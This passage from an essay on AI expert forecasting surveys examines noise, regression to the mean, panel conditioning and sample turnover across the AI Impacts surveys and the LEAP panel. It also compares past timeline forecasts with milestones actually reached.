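Even a large panel can't show whether a different answer reflects a change of mind. Someone who has never worked out a date for high-level machine intelligence might say 40 years on Monday and 60 on Thursday without having learned anything in between.

Suppose each answer is the person's settled view plus a random error with a standard deviation of σ. If the errors are independent of each other and of any revision, then

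variance of observed changes = variance of real revisions + 2σ²

The 2 is there because both answers contain an error. If σ is 25 years, the observed changes will have a spread of about 35 years even if nobody has revised anything. Random errors tend to cancel out in the average, but they make it harder to detect a shift and inflate the number of people who seem to have changed their minds.

Two rounds of a survey give only the left-hand side of this equation. To estimate σ, the team could ask some respondents the same question again after a few weeks, when most will have forgotten their exact answer and little will have happened in AI. A third full round would also help distinguish random variation from lasting changes of view. If people's answers only vary randomly around a fixed view, an unusually late date in round two will appear as a rise followed by a fall, and successive changes will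 have a correlation of −0.5. If people make lasting revisions that are unrelated to one another, the correlation will be zero.

Noise also produces regression to the mean. People who give an extreme answer once will usually give a less extreme one the next time, because the first was extreme partly by chance. The longest forecasts in the panel fit this pattern. Among the 27 people with the fixed-probabilities framing, the mean wait for a 50% probability fell from 453 years to 125, and the mean wait for 90% fell from 11,315 years to 625, while the medians moved by only a few years. The means fell so far because a few very large answers shrank. The people who gave them may have reconsidered, or they may just have typed a different large number. Either way, an analyst who picked out the biggest sceptics of 2016 would probably find them more optimistic in 2019.

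Regression to the mean is a poor explanation for the 14-year shift, though. In 2016 the panel's forecast date was already four years later than the full sample's, so a drift back towards the average would have made its 2019 date earlier.

### Experienced respondents in a growing field

Taking part in a survey can affect a person's later answers, which survey researchers call panel conditioning. A researcher who was asked for numerical AI forecasts in 2016 might have started reading about the subject and updated their views faster than colleagues. Another might have remembered the old answer and stuck to it. A 12-minute survey three years earlier seems unlikely to have had much of either effect, but the 2019 study can't rule them out. Comparing returning respondents with new ones doesn't isolate panel conditioning, because the two groups also differ in background and, in 2019, answered different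 questions.

The team could isolate the effect of repeated surveying by inviting a random half of the first-round respondents to the second round and all of them to the third. The two halves would then differ only in how many surveys they had been invited to take, apart from chance and differences in who replies.

Published results can influence people who have never taken the survey. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, and invitations to later surveys have linked to earlier ones. Some new respondents may therefore know the previous survey's forecast date before they give their own. If they rely on it, successive surveys will look more stable than the researchers' independent views would be.

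A panel of researchers who published in 2015 can at best show how that group has changed, and the group has become a small part of the field. The 2016 team contacted 1,634 authors from NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2019 team contacted 2,652. For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people, a random half of the 2021 authors, which implies over 8,500 in total. Even if every 2015 author had still been publishing at these conferences, they would have made up less than a fifth of the 2021 group. These figures are based on how many people the teams contacted, so they measure growth only roughly. A panel needs to be surveyed alongside a fresh sample, with identical questions, and some of the newcomers should join the panel for the next round.

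### The new samples of 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts returned to the 2016 definition in its 2022 survey, which ran from June to August and had 738 respondents (a 17% response rate). The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. AI Impacts first reported the date as 2059 and described the timeline as about eight years shorter because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years were the time that had passed between the surveys.

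The 2023 survey found a much bigger change. That October, 2,778 researchers answered, a 15% response rate, and the 50% date was 2047, 13 years earlier than in 2022. Grace and colleagues tested the difference among people given the fixed-probabilities framing and got a p-value of 0.0001. They used Yuen's test, which compares means after setting aside the most extreme answers. The date for full automation of labour moved even further, from 2164 to 2116. Yet the 32 milestones that appeared in both surveys were forecast only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them were forecast later.

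Such a series does not track how one group's opinion changed, because the respondents were mostly different each time. Stein-Perlman (2022), in *2022 AI expert survey results*, described that year's respondents as "a mostly-new set of humans". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls the results a consistent shift towards earlier estimates, but the dates it cites moved later before they moved earlier. It puts the 50% date around mid-century in one survey, then at 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

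Grace and colleagues checked one way a change in the sample could have produced the 13-year drop. The 2022 survey covered only authors from NeurIPS and ICML, while the 2023 survey added three more conferences and a journal. The added venues can't explain the drop, because within the 2023 sample, the 50% dates of people who had published at the two original conferences and people who had not were only about three months apart.

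This check is weaker than matching because it compares two groups in the same year. It doesn't show how the NeurIPS and ICML authors who answered in 2023 differ from those who answered in 2022. The conferences had a new year's authors, and recruitment may have changed who replied. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot in which the team offered payment to about 1,000 people and not to another 1,000 or so. Payment raised the response rate, so the team then offered everyone $50. Matching compares each person with themselves, so fixed differences between people don't affect the comparison, even if nobody measured them.

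Still, changes in who responded probably explain little of the 13-year shift. The 11-year regional gap in 2023 would not account for it even if the share of respondents who had studied in Asia had gone from none to all. To explain the shift, an unmeasured trait would have to divide researchers more sharply than region did and become far more or less common within 14 months. It is easier to believe that researchers changed their minds, especially since OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the two surveys. But the samples can't show whether most researchers moved their forecasts by about a decade or a minority moved theirs by much more.

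In 2022, AI Impacts invited everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey to answer again. For those who had answered both, this was a third round, which could provide some direct evidence to help separate lasting revisions from noise. AI Impacts does not appear to have published the matched results. It also ran a survey in 2024 but had not yet released the results when it wrote the FAQ.

Views on the pace of AI progress, like forecast dates, are hard to compare across surveys. In the 2023 survey, 35% of those asked said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Support for slowing AI may well have grown, but the questions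 differ, and we can't tell from the two percentages alone how many people changed their minds.

### A panel with frequent rounds

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in summer 2025, is designed to survey the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, sends monthly surveys to AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Members of the public also answer. In the eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute repeated a first-round question for the first time (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

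The question was how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by impact. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Averaging the levels, weighted by a panelist's probabilities, gives that person's expected level.

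Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people (74%) stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% went up and 11% went down by more than a level.

Roughly 40 people went up and 29 went down. The rise in the mean is the net change, after these opposite movements partly cancelled out. The gross change counts movement in both directions, and in nine months a quarter of the panel moved by more than the distance between electricity and agriculture. Two separate samples could have shown the modest net rise but not these individual changes. Some of the movement is presumably noise, and the institute could estimate how much by repeating a question in consecutive months.

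LEAP also shows that a larger panel can detect smaller changes. If individual changes follow a bell curve, the share of people who moved by more than a level implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. A mean rise of 0.20 levels would then be more than three standard errors from zero in a group of 264, but only about 1.6 in a group of 49, which would not be statistically significant.

These results don't show whether machine learning researchers have changed their timelines. For example, someone who moves the arrival of high-level machine intelligence from 2070 to 2045 may have no reason to change a forecast about society in 2040. The panel also mixes several professions, and the superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, so its average depends on who is in it. Panel conditioning is also a bigger worry here than in a two-survey panel, because people who forecast every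 month get far more practice than people surveyed twice, three years apart.

In the eighth round, the institute did ask about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a system that beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happens. If the institute repeats the question, it will have timing forecasts made by the same people at different dates, for a much larger group than the 49.

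### Forecasts and outcomes

A panel can show that people changed their minds, but judging whether their new forecasts are better requires comparing them with events. AI mastered Atari in March 2020. The 2019 sample's forecast of 2024 was closer than the 2016 sample's forecast of late 2033, though most of that improvement disappears if one averages the probabilities. The 2019 respondents answered only five to six months before the result came out and still expected to wait more than four years.

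A good forecast can still have a milestone arrive early, because about half of all events should come before their 50% dates. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the aggregate curves to simulate how many milestones should have happened by the start of 2022. The 2016 forecasts implied 3.9, with a 95% range of one to seven, and two had happened (Atari and poker). The 2019 forecasts implied 1.65, with a range of zero to four, and one had happened. If anything, the researchers were slightly too optimistic, but the ranges are so wide that almost any result would have fallen inside them. The count of milestones reached may also be too low. For example, Zhang and colleagues thought that language models might already be able to write a good history essay, but knew of nobody who had tested it.

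More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. So a group that revises more than another, as LEAP's superforecasters did, may have done so only because its earlier forecasts were further off.

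In LEAP's eighth round, panelists forecast the length of the longest software task that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had measured a model from Anthropic at 3 hours and 6 minutes, with more than seven months of the year left.

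The mathematics milestones are harder to score. In 2019, the median respondent with the fixed-probabilities framing gave AI an even chance of matching the best Putnam entrants within 12.5 years, or by about 2032, and of proving publishable theorems within 20 years, or by about 2039. The theorem milestone requires a system to come up with such theorems itself and prove them "routinely and autonomously", so a single proof of a famous conjecture doesn't meet it. Assessments of the field can also go out of date quickly. Grace and colleagues mention that the AI Index, an annual report on AI progress, placed AI behind humans in competition mathematics in April 2024. Three months later, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

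As more milestones are met, Zhang and colleagues intend to score the researchers' forecasts and see whether accuracy on milestones correlates with particular views of machine intelligence. With matched respondents, they could also check whether those who revised their forecasts moved closer to the truth. But milestone forecasts and machine intelligence forecasts were almost unrelated in the 2019 sample, so how well a researcher predicted the Atari or Putnam competition milestones may not help show whether 2062 or 2076 was the better forecast for machine intelligence.
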